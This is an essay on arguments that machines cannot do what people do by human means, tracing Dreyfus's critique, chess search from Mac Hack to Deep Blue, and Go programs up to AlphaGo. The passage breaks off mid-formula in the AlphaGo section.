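# Capabilities that machines reached without thinking as people do, from chess search to language models

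## The argument from a missing human ability

Since the 1950s, critics of artificial intelligence have argued that machines cannot do certain tasks because they lack something people use to do them. A critic might reason that people play chess with intuition and computers have none, so no computer will play master chess. Critics have made the same kind of argument about Go, translation, conversation, mathematics, driving and common sense. What machines are said to lack varies with the task, and may be a body, understanding or knowledge of the world. Machines now do much, though not all, of what these critics ruled out, often by methods that look little like a person's. People now make the same kind of argument about future systems, so it matters how the old ones fared and why.

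A capability is a task that a system can do to a stated standard, whatever goes on inside it. A mechanism is the process inside a person or a machine that produces the result. A mechanism-based argument moves from a fact about mechanism to a conclusion about capability:

1. People do X by means of M.
2. This machine lacks M.
3. So this machine cannot do X.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because even if people need M to do X, something else may be able to do X without M. A person needs lungs to carry a sack of cement up a hill, but a lorry, which has no lungs, can carry it too.

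*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, is a recent statement of the gap. It sums up the mistake as "This mind isn't humanlike. So it can't work!" and pairs it with the opposite mistake of inferring that a mind that works must be humanlike. It compares the critic to someone who expects a robotic arm to fail because it lacks blood, as a human arm would.

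Adding the premise that nothing except M can do X makes the argument valid, but that premise needs support. Experience might provide some, if everything that has ever done X has used M. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) recalled that most scientists of Alan Turing's day denied, on roughly this basis, that intelligent machinery was feasible. He called this reasoning "biological induction". It is weak evidence, because all the examples are animals with a common ancestry and nobody had yet tried very hard to build anything else. An argument that every method other than M must fail would be better support. Such arguments are rare, but the best early critic of AI tried to supply one.

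Philosophers call the possibility that the bare argument overlooks multiple realizability: the thesis that different underlying mechanisms can produce one function or mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, against theorists who held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, granted that "pain is a brain state" makes sense, much as "water is H2O" does. He doubted that it was true. In a passage that the course notes *Putnam on identity theory* reproduce, he observed that the theory collapses if even one psychological term applies to both a mammal and an octopus while the physical state behind it differs in the two animals. Some philosophers replied, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's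 *Multiple Realizability* records, that the supposedly different cases may have a physical property in common after all. Arguments about capabilities can leave that dispute open, since they concern results and not pains. They need only the humbler point that Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made about flight: aeroplanes do not fly as birds do. (Armer's paper on attitudes toward intelligent machines bears the date 30 September 1960 in a bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduced.)

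The point about flight removes an obstacle by showing that a task could have a second mechanism. But many people built wings before anyone built a working aeroplane, and the possibility of a second mechanism does not show that anyone has found one or that the machine being tested has it.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "machines can't do X" may mean that no machine will ever do X, that machines of the present kind won't, or that a machine that does X won't understand what it is doing.

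Different evidence counts against each of the three claims. A single machine that does X, however it works, refutes the claim about all machines. If that machine is of a new kind, the claim about present machines survives and the critic was right. But the critic has to say what "the present kind" is, or they can attribute any success to a new kind. No performance directly refutes the claim about understanding because, unlike the other two, it is not a prediction about performance. The philosopher John Searle, its best-known defender, could watch a machine converse perfectly and still maintain it.

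People slide, often without noticing, between claims about what a machine can do and claims about whether it truly creates or understands. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that as late as 2020, some people believed no machine could draw a picture that a mildly savvy audience would take for human art. Once machines did so, a different objection remained, that what a computer draws is never *true* art. That objection may be correct, but it is not what the earlier sceptics had predicted. Enthusiasts make the opposite move, concluding from a good performance that the machine must understand.

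### The kinds of program

The claim about present machines depends on what kinds there are. Most of the programs the early critics had in mind were symbolic programs, which work by explicit rules and symbols written by their programmers. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes an early one, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on in 1957. It searched for proofs in elementary logic and found them for 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Anyone with patience can find out why a symbolic program did something by tracing the rule it followed.

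A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which it learns from examples or from trial and error. Nobody writes the rule it ends up following. The idea is as old as the Logic Theorist. In January 1957, Frank Rosenblatt proposed his Perceptron, a device that would learn to give the same output for every image in a class. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a Perceptron with one layer of units could not compute some simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. According to Chauvet, work on symbolic programs then received nearly all the research money and journal space until networks revived in the 1980s.

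A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its makers usually train it further on instructions, on people's feedback or on answers they can check. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Like most neural networks today, language models run on digital computers, as the Logic Theorist did.

### Dreyfus's case against digital computers

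*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) is the fullest early statement of a mechanism-based argument. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, wrote it for RAND after giving an informal talk there in August 1964. His targets included Simon's 1957 forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus asked how far people could program a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns, and he left aside whether machines could be conscious or fall in love. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had succeeded quickly at first and then stalled, while work on pattern recognition had started late and stalled early.

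He explained the stall by three forms of information processing that people use and programs do not.

Dreyfus took the idea of *fringe consciousness* from the psychologist William James. It is marginal awareness of things that a person never examines but that still affect what the person sees. For example, we notice the ticking of a clock only when it stops. Someone who knows a house sees its front as thicker than a façade because they are faintly aware of the rest of the building behind it. According to Dreyfus, a chess player finds the promising part of the board in this way, before calculating anything. Fringe consciousness lets a person take a great deal into account without going through it item by item.

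*Telling the essential from the accidental* means seeing what matters in a problem, and it comes before any search for a solution. When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program to solve logic problems by planning, they first sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus remarked that they had done this sorting themselves, before the actual programming began. In his view, the programmers supplied the insight and the program only did the remaining search.

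*Tolerance of ambiguity* lets people make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the United States designed nuclear weapons. The listener uses the situation to narrow the meaning without having to make it exact.

Dreyfus thought that recognising complex patterns takes a special combination of all three, as when someone identifies an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical Cézanne.

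Dreyfus saw that this three-step argument lacked a premise. He conceded that, for all he had shown, digital computers might process the same information "in their own way". He also granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, though nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. He therefore set out to prove the missing premise, that the human forms of processing are "indispensable", and offered an argument for each form.

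The argument about fringe consciousness uses the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor can usually rely on age, jockey and past form, but occasionally the result depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. The argument about essentials is that a program that decides what is essential in an open-ended problem needs a second program to structure that decision, which needs a third, and so on without end unless a human programmer steps in. The argument about ambiguity is that each word helps to fix the meaning of its context and the context fixes the meaning of each word, so a machine that must make every meaning exact has no exact meaning to start from.

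These arguments have real force against the programs of 1965. But they all assume that a computer must treat each relevant fact as a separate, explicit item and decide what to do with it. Symbolic programs of that period did work more or less like that. It is much less clear that a neural network does, since its weights can let many features of an input affect the output together, without any list of facts to go through. Dreyfus drew his conclusion about digital computers in general, but his arguments support it only for a certain way of using them. He knew of a learning program for pattern recognition, by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler, that generated and evaluated its own tests for features, but he counted it as brute-force enumeration and noted that it recognised only five letters.

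He then sorted intelligent activity into four areas and gave a forecast for each.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Programs he thought suitable | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision trees, list search | Programmable |
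| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter and are not explicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, open-ended problems, translation of natural language, varied and distorted patterns | None | "Totally intractable" |
| Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context; people mostly learn by rule | Nim, draughts, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Exact procedures, or search with a limit on its growth | Programmable |
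| Complex formal | The rules are exact, but the possibilities are too many to work through | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Search with rules of thumb to cut it down | Open "to only a small extent" |

("Decidable" mathematics is the part in which a fixed procedure can settle every question.)

Dreyfus meant the table as an attack on the idea of a continuum, in which each success brings the next one closer. He thought success at nim or simple logic was no reason to expect success with riddles. He recommended that people and computers work together, with the person finding the interesting line of attack and the machine doing the counting.

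Dreyfus's table is a claim about the machines of his time, not all machines. He wrote in his summary that progress in the two difficult areas must await computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only known prototype was the human brain. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had wondered about a computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. It is hard to judge whether neural networks contradict Dreyfus's claim. They run on ordinary digital computers, but the way they handle information looks much closer to what Shannon had in mind. Dreyfus's wording does not settle whether the hardware or the way of handling information should decide.

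### How such an argument can turn out

If a machine without M comes to do X, or appears to, there are at least three ways to describe what happened, and they reflect very differently on the critic.

M may be part of how humans do X without contributing anything the task requires. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without any equivalent of a bird's feathers.

Alternatively, something else in the machine may do what M does in people. Flapping drives a bird forward, and an engine does the same for an aeroplane. Someone who insisted that a flying machine must flap would have been wrong about the mechanism but right that something had to drive it forward. Results alone cannot distinguish this case from the one in which M contributed nothing. Telling them apart requires checking whether anything inside the machine plays M's role, which can be hard to establish for a large neural network.

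A machine can also pass a test without reaching the capability that people had in mind when they chose it. Dreyfus's example was Edward Feigenbaum's program EPAM, which reproduced quite closely the way people learn to associate nonsense syllables. Feigenbaum called this a simplified case of language learning. Dreyfus answered that it was not language learning at all, because experimenters had adopted nonsense syllables to keep meaning out of the task. EPAM did match human subjects, but the match was evidence about conditioning rather than language learning.

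This last description is often correct, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a critic can use it after every success. Naming the test beforehand guards against this. Armer had asked for such a test, a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time and that everyone would agree took thinking. In a footnote, Dreyfus proposed the activities in his non-formal area, including translation and riddles, as milestones of the kind Armer wanted. He added that a machine that reached them could not be a digital computer.

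## Chess, and the claim that it needs intuition or general intelligence

Chess makes a good first case because people on both sides wrote down forecasts that a match could settle.

In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He thought that masters choose moves by heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which continuations to examine. He expected researchers to discover these rules by listening to players think aloud, and then to write them into programs. The early programs did little to support his forecast. According to Dreyfus, the program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Its makers rated it and its two main rivals "mediocre".

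Dreyfus thought that heuristics left out half of what a player does. In a transcript that Simon had used, a player notices that an opposing rook is undefended and then works out a way to win it. Dreyfus called this working through possibilities one at a time "counting out". He called the noticing "zeroing in" and argued that it could not also be counting out. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly be checking every piece and its defenders in turn.

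Dreyfus thought that unconscious counting out would make the player's behavior harder to explain. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, he argued, it should continue until the best move comes to mind. If it is poor, the player gains nothing by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He concluded that zeroing in was the work of fringe consciousness, which draws on the whole board at once. He thought programs failed at chess because they lacked this global awareness to keep the number of possibilities from exploding.

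The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a broader claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and formal systems. He speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that a program that could do this would not limit itself to chess. He presented this as a personal opinion that he might revise.

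Garry Kasparov, the world champion, used the same idea to argue that a computer could not become champion. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, quotes him as saying in 1989 that a computer able to beat the champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible.

### Mac Hack, and what Dreyfus had claimed

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged the game. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment.

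The result is weak evidence of how strong Mac Hack was. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, argues that even this was generous and that he was a beginner.

Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about the programs of 1965 and had predicted nothing, and he said the same to Hoekenga forty years later. He was right about that one sentence, but he had also forecast that chess would be open to digital computers "to only a small extent" and that significant developments would come from a different kind of machine. His critics, for their part, have attributed more to him than the 1965 paper contains. MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, for example, reports that his later books said formidable chess computers would always be fiction.

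Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, put the point as a dilemma about whether Mac Hack was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not world champion or did not think like a person, then he had no disagreement with researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence. If he said yes and admitted he had been wrong about chess, then the method that led to that mistake might also lead him to a mistake about translation.

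Papert's reply is angry and often unfair in tone, but several of its arguments are good. Dreyfus had explained why programs did well at draughts and badly at chess by saying that a draughts program can explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert calculated that, with about seven legal moves in each position, this would mean exploring 7^20 lines, or about 80 quadrillion. At a million lines a second, that would take some 2,500 years. So Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which was good enough to beat a former Connecticut champion, could not have been exploring everything. Dreyfus had therefore been wrong to treat the two games as different in kind when they differed only in degree.

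He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm would work, and of ignoring the size of the computers. The second objection has held up better than anything else in his reply. Even if the failures showed that chess was beyond the machines of the 1950s, Papert said, one could still ask about a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity.

Papert also defended Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of implying in a 1962 article that the championship was near. Papert answered that the article was about rules for guiding human players to mating combinations, and that Simon and his colleagues had published their frank assessment of chess programs four months later. That seems to clear Simon of misleading anyone, but his forecast was still wrong. The ten years were up by January 1968, when Papert wrote, and Papert claimed no more for Mac Hack than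 "creditably good tournament chess".

### How a program searches

Game-tree search means choosing a move by examining possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. Claude Shannon published the basic method in 1950. A program that follows it does these things:

1. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth.
2. It scores each position at the end of a line with an evaluation function, a rule that judges a position without playing it out.
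3. It works backwards. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the reply that is worst for itself and takes the lowest score. Where it is to move, it takes the highest.
4. It plays the move with the best resulting score.

Programmers call steps 3 and 4 minimax. The simplest evaluation function adds up the pieces, with perhaps one point for a pawn, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Shannon suggested also counting each side's legal moves and checking whether pawns are isolated, blocked or free to advance.

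Searching every line is hard because there are so many. A common estimate is that a position has 35 legal moves on average (Papert used 30). With 35 moves, looking ahead 12 half-moves, six by each player, gives 35^12 lines, about 3.4 × 10^18. A machine that scored 200 million positions a second would need over 500 years. Shannon thought full search impractical for this reason and preferred programs that picked out a few promising moves and followed those. Simon wanted this too, and thought people played this way.

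Alpha-beta pruning removes much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose a program has found that move A leads to a level position against the best reply. The first reply it examines to move B wins a rook for the opponent. The opponent may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the program can drop B without examining the other 34. The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree.

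How much work this avoids depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it looks at the harmless replies to B first, it must work through them before finding the one that refutes B. In the ideal case, it always tries the best move first. To show that a line is bad, it then needs only one strong reply at each of the opponent's turns but must still check every alternative at its own, so about half the levels of the tree stop branching. For an even number of half-moves *n*, the number of final positions falls from 35^*n* to 2 × 35^(*n*/2) − 1.

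| Half-moves ahead | Lines in a full search | Time at 200 million a second | Lines with ideal pruning | Time at 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 9 seconds | 86,000 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 3 hours | 3 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 160 days | 105 million | Half a second |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 535 years | 3.7 × 10^9 | 18 seconds |

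No program orders its moves perfectly, because that would require having the best move already, and then there would be no need to search. But a crude ordering gets a good part of the saving. For instance, a program can try captures first, because they refute many bad moves.

Dreyfus had argued that only global awareness could stop the explosion of possibilities, and that every known heuristic either risked throwing out good moves or left the explosion in place. Alpha-beta pruning throws out no move that could change the result of the search. It doesn't stop the explosion, since the numbers in the fourth column still grow exponentially, but it doubles the depth that a fast enough machine can reach. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program was already using it in the 1950s, according to Hoekenga, but didn't have a fast enough machine.

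Programmers found this out gradually. In the 1960s an MIT program that examined only selected moves lost a match by telegraph to a Moscow program that examined every move to a fixed depth. By 1980 Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with special chess circuits, could examine 160,000 positions a second, and it became the first machine to reach master level.

### Deep Blue

A team at IBM built the chess machine Deep Blue in the 1990s. Its first version lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the version that played him again in May 1997. It had 30 processors, each controlling 16 chips made for chess, for a total of 480. One processor searched the first few levels of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the others. Those processors searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which typically searched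 the last four or five half-moves and scored the results.

Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* gives its average speed as about 200 million positions a second, and most popular accounts repeat that figure. The builders' paper gives an average of 126 million over the match's longer searches, with about 100 million for positions full of forcing moves, close to 200 million for quiet ones, and a peak of 330 million. At 126 million positions a second, the full search in the table's last row would take about 850 years and the ideally pruned one 29 seconds. In practice, a three-minute search examined roughly 23 billion positions and covered every line to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves. That count is about six times the ideal minimum for 12 half-moves, partly because the machine searched particular lines more deeply.

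The builders deliberately gave Deep Blue search extensions, which made it search some lines more deeply, because they knew that strong players calculate some lines much further than any uniform search could reach. One of their earlier machines, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who plainly saw further than it did. In Deep Blue, a line earned credit when a position had only one good move, or very few, and the machine searched lines with enough credit more deeply. From tests on a smaller version of the machine, the builders estimated that a search with a nominal depth of 12 half-moves followed some lines for as many as 40. The extensions reduced the uniform depth by about two half-moves.

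The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up their values. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square. Others combined several facts: a rook gained the most value on an open file (a column without pawns), less if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and less still if another piece guarded that pawn. Some values changed as pieces left the board. People chose the patterns and set most of the values by hand. Hsu aimed to include every pattern he could find in chess books, and then to add more for every known weakness of computers.

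After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. They drew on the games against Kasparov and on practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who became their consultant after beating a small version of the machine 2–0. Grandmasters also supplied an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the builders list a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for their success.

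"Brute force" therefore only partly describes Deep Blue. Dreyfus's complaint that the insight comes from the programmers was still largely true in 1997, since Benjamin and his colleagues had done much of the work of deciding what matters in a position. But they had done so beforehand and in general terms. During a game, the machine had to find where to look in each position without their help, a task Dreyfus had attributed to zeroing in.

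Kasparov won the first game. He planned to play in an "anticomputer" style, aiming for blocked positions, where machines usually played without a plan. In the second game he got such a position and offered a pawn that he expected the machine to take. It continued its attack instead, and Kasparov resigned. Others soon showed that he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. In the sixth he made a mistake in the opening and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3.5–2.5. He hinted that a person had intervened in the second game, but Hoekenga found no real evidence of this.

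Six games with one bad blunder are weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but they do show that a digital computer could compete with the best player in the world, which is more than "a small extent". Simon's forecast had come true thirty years late and by a route he had not expected, since Deep Blue's strength came more from the number of positions it examined than from rules of thumb taken from masters' reports of their thinking.

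### What people said the result meant

Hofstadter had changed his mind before the decisive match. In February 1996, after the first Deep Blue had won a single game from Kasparov, he said: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared this to flying without flapping one's wings. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but had concluded that one could play chess without deep thinking. He now thought music and literature were the activities that needed a soul.

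Hofstadter honestly retracted his claim about capability but kept his claim about what goes on inside the machine. He also repeated the old argument with a new task, since his reasons for thinking that music needs a soul sound a lot like his earlier reasons for thinking that chess needed general intelligence.

Davis, a computer scientist writing between the two matches, called Hofstadter's 1979 prediction thoroughly disproved. He wrote that Deep Blue could produce a superb move but could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" But he also thought the 1996 match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. The 1997 result weakens that argument, at least for chess. Deep Blue still could not step outside the game, but its builders did so for it, using the year between the matches to find and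 fix its weaknesses.

Other commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all, because it searched "blindly" and did not understand what it was doing. McDermott (1997) rejected this argument in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, though he agreed that the machine was not really intelligent. His reason was that it was narrow and could not recognise a chess piece or chat about the game. He did not count the blind search against it, because he held that any explanation of intelligence must at some level refer to steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. A year earlier, he had told his students at Yale that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

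When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked, "How do you know?" Grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. He did suspect that grandmasters work differently from Deep Blue. Perhaps they compare the position with 10,000 others they have studied, and the right one "just occurs to them". A computer that did this would have to check the 10,000 openly, and people would call it blind, as they did Deep Blue's search.

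The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review (2007), writing that Kasparov's brain is itself, as far as anyone knows, a "massively parallel search engine" with excellent methods for ignoring unpromising branches. Saying that Kasparov uses intuition, he argued, only means that Kasparov doesn't know how he does it. Since nobody else knows either, Dennett concluded that there is no evidence that Kasparov's means are so very unlike Deep Blue's. He and Dreyfus had published a debate in 2005, *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?*, and both were still arguing the question in 2007.

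Dennett seems to infer too much from our not knowing how brains work, which is the reverse of the mistake that Good called biological induction. If nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chooses a move, nobody knows that it searches. Dennett grants that the tree of positions Kasparov explicitly evaluates probably has a dramatically different shape from Deep Blue's. He can still call both processes search, but the word then covers almost any computation that ends in a choice, and Dreyfus could accept that Kasparov searches in that sense without giving up much.

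Dreyfus's argument against unconscious counting is not decisive either. He asked what anyone could gain by switching from one version of a process to a slower version of the same process. Deep Blue did something close to this because it needed both a fast, simple search, run on chips that its builders could not alter, and a slower, more flexible search, run on its processors. A brain could work in a similar way, but we would need evidence about brains to know whether it does. A later section covers the studies of chess masters.

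By 2007 Dreyfus had shifted his emphasis. He told Hoekenga that brute force in a formal domain, one with exact rules like chess, "doesn't tell us anything at all interesting about intelligence". He compared Deep Blue to an ape that climbs a tree and thinks it is on the way to the moon. He may be right that chess was no step towards general intelligence. But in 1965 he had counted chess, despite its exact rules, among the activities that *presuppose* the human forms of information processing.

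The optimists had made a related mistake. Shannon hoped that chess would act as a wedge for attacking more significant problems, and many early researchers expected a chess program to teach them what intelligence is. They disagreed with Hofstadter about how soon a machine would master chess, but like him they assumed that this would bring much progress beyond the game, and Deep Blue brought almost none.

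Searle told Hoekenga that Deep Blue never played chess, because it did not know that this was a knight and that was a rook. His claim was about understanding, and the match neither supported nor weakened it.

### Engines and people since 1997

In the next well-known matches, Vladimir Kramnik drew with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003. Chess programs on an ordinary laptop now play far better than any human champion, and professionals use them to prepare for games against other people. One of the strongest, AlphaZero, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, without the grandmasters' advice that Deep Blue had needed.

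## Go, and the claim that search could not work

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many critics turned to Go. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, recalled their argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). They said his team had tailored its methods to one narrow problem and predicted that no program would ever challenge the best Go players.

Two players take turns placing identical stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

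In *The Mystery of Go* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good called the game's principles "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". A strong player may like a move because it looks influential, or dislike it because it is too timid, and often cannot explain to a beginner why one move is better than another. Good concluded that Go would be even harder to program than chess, but he named two ways to do it: put the principles into exact terms, or write a program that learns.

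Others were less careful. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said, "You have to make a program play smart like a person." Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people. According to the article itself, even a decent game would require the kind of intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence".

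Go programs of the time were weak enough to justify pessimism. In 1998 very strong players could still beat a program after giving it 25 to 30 free moves. Fotland had already tried to make his program play like a person. It recognised about 1,100 patterns, used about 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group", and considered only five or ten of the roughly 200 legal moves in a position.

Fotland claims that brute force will fail and that a program must therefore play like a person. The second claim follows from the first only if those are the only two ways to play.

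### Why the method that won at chess failed at Go

Go makes both halves of Deep Blue's method harder, the search and the scoring of positions.

Go has about 200 legal moves in a position, compared with 35 in chess, so its tree of continuations grows much faster. The New York Times calculated that a program looking 14 half-moves ahead would have to examine about ten thousand trillion positions, even with good pruning. A machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to do this for one move.

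Scoring the positions is arguably the worse problem. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go a player has to know which stones to count. A group is "alive" if the opponent can never capture it, and a single stone can decide whether a group lives or dies. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group is alive might require searching between a thousand and a million positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups at once, and each can affect its neighbours. So a program could search for a year and a half without identifying which of the positions it had reached were good.

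### Forecasts that assumed the method

Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, put a number on the difficulty in a 2006 article in the Taipei Times. His estimate went like this:

1. Scoring a Go position takes at least 100 times as long as scoring a chess position.
2. Go offers four times as many moves at each turn.
3. Together, these mean that playing Go in the way computers play chess needs about 10^27 times as much computing power.
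4. Computing power doubles every 18 months, so such a machine might arrive "sometime in the 22nd century".

(The newspaper prints the factor as "1,027", having lost the superscript. A factor of 1,027 would take only 15 years.)

The last step is correct, since 10^27 is about 90 doublings, or 135 years. But the result depends heavily on how far ahead the program has to look, which the article does not mention. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by four, so a factor of 10^27 corresponds to looking about 41 half-moves ahead without pruning. For Deep Blue's 12 half-moves, the same assumptions give a factor of 100 × 4^12, or about 1.7 billion, which is 31 doublings, or 46 years. Ideal alpha-beta pruning roughly halves the exponent, which reduces the factor to 100 × 4^6, or about 410,000, and the time to 19 doublings, or 28 years. Go may well require a deeper search than chess, because the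 defects of a bad move can take longer to appear, but nobody knew how much deeper.

A year later, Hsu forecast that brute force would produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He proposed stronger pruning, and storing the result of a local fight to reuse until something nearby changed. He expected better chips to allow 100 trillion positions a second, and had a "gut feeling" that one trillion would be enough. Hsu and Myers were both thinking of a chess-like machine, but the dates they gave were about a century apart.

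Hsu's date turned out to be right, but the program that beat the best players did not use his method, so his success is weak evidence for his reasoning. Myers made a different mistake. If his assumptions were sound, he had calculated how long one method would take, which is at most an upper limit on the wait. He gave no reason to think that nobody would find a faster method.

Some people guessed what the faster method would be. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) reprinted, with comments, an article from the same year in which a Go programmer said that a strong program would have to learn from its own mistakes, and that "no one knows how to do that yet". The ChessBase editors expected number-crunching to work instead. When Myers made his estimate, a team at Microsoft in Cambridge was already building a program from the moves in 180,000 professional games. It chose a move in about ten milliseconds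 and played slightly worse than an average European club player. Thore Graepel, a member of the team, said he believed that Go "requires certain human characteristics", including visual recognition and matching shapes. Ten years later he was one of the developers of the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The first big advance came in 2006, when Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in his program Crazy Stone. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on a similar program called Fuego, explain the method. The program repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

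1. It follows a path through the tree of moves it has built so far until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. From there, it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It notes who won and updates the statistics of every position along the path.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

Playing random games to the end avoids the problem of scoring an unfinished position, because anyone can score a finished game by the rules. Both sides play equally badly in these games, so if random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better. These win rates are least reliable when a player must find one exact reply, which random play will usually miss.

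The program spends most of its time on moves that have done well and some on moves it has hardly tried. At the end, it normally plays the move with the most wins, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is a safer choice than one that won seven of ten.

In 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9-by-9 board. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs on the full board, and Crazy Stone had beaten a professional after being given a four-stone head start. Schaeffer and colleagues called the method "intelligence-free artificial intelligence" and expected it to reach grandmaster level eventually, though they admitted that progress had slowed.

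Monte Carlo tree search was already a counterexample to Fotland's choice between brute force and playing like a person. It chose moves by simulating thousands of random games, which no person does, and it did not try to examine every line. It still overtook the programs built on human Go knowledge.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks in its program AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained it.

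AlphaGo's developers began with a *policy network*, which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. They showed it 30 million positions from games people had played on an online server and adjusted its weights to raise the probability of the move the human had played. On positions it had not seen before, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They also trained a much cruder policy that matched only 24% of human moves but ran over a thousand times faster.

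A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

Finally, they trained a *value network* to estimate who will win from a given position. At first they trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. They solved this by having the improved policy network play itself 30 million times and taking one position from each game.

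During a match, AlphaGo searches the tree with help from both networks. At each step down the tree it chooses the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

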